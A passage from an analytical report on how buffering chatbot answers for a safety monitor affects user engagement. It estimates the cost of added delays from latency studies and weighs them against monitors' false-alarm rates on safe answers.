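This gives a safety team a reason to prefer a short buffer followed by streaming over holding the whole answer and showing it all at once, but the site tested neither directly. It replayed text that already existed, so nobody had to wait for a model to write. At 80 tokens per second, a held answer of 400 tokens would appear all at once after five seconds, and that wait might make the answer seem more considered or just annoy the reader. No group saw a short buffer before a normal stream. Many of the replayed questions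 were also short and common, such as asking for the capital of France. Replays had no detectable effect on whether visitors asked another question, so people may judge such answers harshly without using the chatbot less.

A service can also check the whole answer and then release it gradually. Tan and colleagues' server probably did something similar by accident, since GPT-4o must often have finished writing before the 9- or 20-second delay ended. Participants who had those delays rated the answers at least as highly as those who had the 2-second delay.

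### The pace people prefer

In *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025) asked 297 people to imagine they were writing a story or a business text with an AI tool. When participants pressed a button, the tool's continuation appeared at 160, 600 or 6,000 words per minute, or with its letters in backwards or random order. The researchers assigned texts to speeds at random.

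Participants found 600 words per minute, the middle of the three speeds, the most comfortable to read. They also rated the quality of the text slightly higher at that speed. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average was 0.96, compared with 0.89 at the slow speed and 0.82 at the fast one. They did not reliably like the middle speed more than the other two or say they would be more willing to use it.

Zhou and colleagues call 600 words per minute slightly faster than average reading, but it is 2.5 times Brysbaert's average of 238. They tested no pace between 600 and 6,000, so the best pace could be well above 600.

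A display at 600 words per minute would also let an ordinary model get far enough ahead for the monitor to check the text, but a 300-word answer would take 30 seconds to appear instead of five. If the 1.3-point rule applied to a deliberately slow display, follow-up questions would fall by about 3.4 points. The actual drop would probably be smaller, because an average reader needs 75 seconds for 300 words and would still be reading when the last word appeared. Someone who only wants the final line would have to wait the full 25 extra seconds.

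### Why the laboratory and field results differ

The results conflict less than they seem to. On compar:IA, too, waits of up to about 40 seconds had almost no effect, and most of the loss came from waits of around a minute or longer. Tan and colleagues never made anyone wait more than about 20 seconds for the first word.

Their experiment was also too small to detect a modest loss. With about 80 people per delay and so much variation in the number of prompts, it could reliably detect only differences of about 1.2 prompts per person or more, a fifth of the average. On compar:IA, a wait 2.7 times as long reduced follow-up questions by about 8 percent.

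The participants were also earning $4 for completing three assigned tasks, so they were less free to stop than a visitor to a free website, who can close the page at any time.

The studies also measured different waits. Tan and colleagues delayed the first word and then kept the pace constant, while Chen and colleagues measured the time to the last word, which also grows when the text arrives slowly. This may explain why people in the laboratory rated answers that started later as more thoughtful, while voters on compar:IA showed no detectable preference for slower answers. Neither difference explains the early loss in WildChat, which remains the best evidence that even short waits matter.

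### The likely cost of 0.4, 3 and 7 seconds

The 1.3-point rule gives a rough estimate of the cost of a delay. If an answer normally takes W seconds to finish and the service adds D seconds, then

lost follow-up questions per 1,000 conversations ≈ 13 × log₂((W + D) ÷ W).

The table applies this to the median wait on compar:IA and to a typical short answer, which takes 8 seconds (3 before the first word and 5 to write 400 tokens). The last column applies the WildChat estimates to that service's median reply. Each range in that column runs from the estimate based on the ordinary comparison to the one based on congestion. Talk radio usually uses a seven-second delay.

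| Added delay | compar:IA, normally 26 s | Short answer, normally 8 s | WildChat, normally 6 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 s | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7–1 |
| 3 s | 2 | 6 | 5–6 |
| 7 s | 4–5 | 12 | 9–12 |

For comparison, visitors to compar:IA asked about 230 follow-up questions per 1,000 conversations, and WildChat users sent another message after about 390 of every 1,000 replies.

All of these figures are extrapolated, because neither service added a fixed delay. The estimate of 2 for a three-second delay on compar:IA is the safest, because a typical change in congestion there made answers take about 10 percent longer (2.6 seconds on a 26-second wait) and reduced follow-up questions by about two per 1,000 conversations. The middle column is less certain, because 8 seconds is shorter than the median wait in even the fastest tenth of compar:IA conversations.

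The estimates for 0.4 seconds are the most speculative. WildChat recorded times in whole seconds, so its data can't show the effect of a delay shorter than a second. If the loss on compar:IA starts only with very long waits, the true loss there from a 0.4-second delay is close to zero. But if users of fast services are as sensitive as the early drop in WildChat suggests, the loss for a chatbot that normally answers in a second or two could be higher than the table shows. Tan and colleagues mention an older experiment in which an extra half second after every action made people explore interactive charts less thoroughly. A chatbot's buffer is less disruptive because it doesn't slow down typing or scrolling.

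More direct evidence on a seven-second delay is mixed. Waiting seven extra seconds for the first word did not make people prompt less in Tan and colleagues' experiment, but five extra seconds made people less willing to talk to Maslych and colleagues' virtual characters again.

The table is also based on the assumption that the last word arrives late by the full delay, which a buffer can avoid. At 25 tokens per second, Yu and colleagues' one-clause buffer delays the first words by 0.4 seconds, but the last words arrive almost on time.

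### Safe answers interrupted by mistake

A delay affects every user, while a false alarm takes a whole answer away from one person. How often false alarms happen depends on the test as well as the monitor. Yu and colleagues' monitor interrupted 7.41 percent of safe answers in tests where a large version of Qwen3Guard-Stream interrupted 9.3 percent. In Alibaba's tests, Qwen3Guard-Stream interrupted 1.9 percent of harmless WildChat conversations. The 1.9 percent figure is probably closest to ordinary use, because safety test sets contain many sensitive questions. The version or settings of Qwen3Guard-Stream may also have differed between the tests.

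Suppose an interruption costs the user 30 seconds, to rephrase the question and wait for a new answer. This is an assumption, since none of these researchers timed it. The average cost per safe answer is then

false-alarm rate × 30 seconds.

At a false alarm rate of 7.41 percent, the average time lost is 2.2 seconds, more than five times the 0.4-second buffer. At 1.9 percent it is about 0.6 seconds. False alarms take less time than the buffer only when the rate is below about 1.3 percent. Some users lose more time than the average, because a nurse who asks about overdoses or a novelist writing about a murder will get far more false alarms than someone who asks for recipes. They may give up on the chatbot.

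Users lose this time whether the service stops, withdraws or holds back the text, but a buffer makes the loss easier to reduce because the service can pause a flagged answer for a second check. If that check takes two seconds and 7.41 percent of safe answers need it, it delays safe answers by an average of 0.15 seconds. In one test, a second monitor cleared about three quarters of PGuard's false alarms. If it did as well here, the average time lost would fall from 2.2 seconds to about 0.7, including the time for the second check, but it might also clear some harmful answers.
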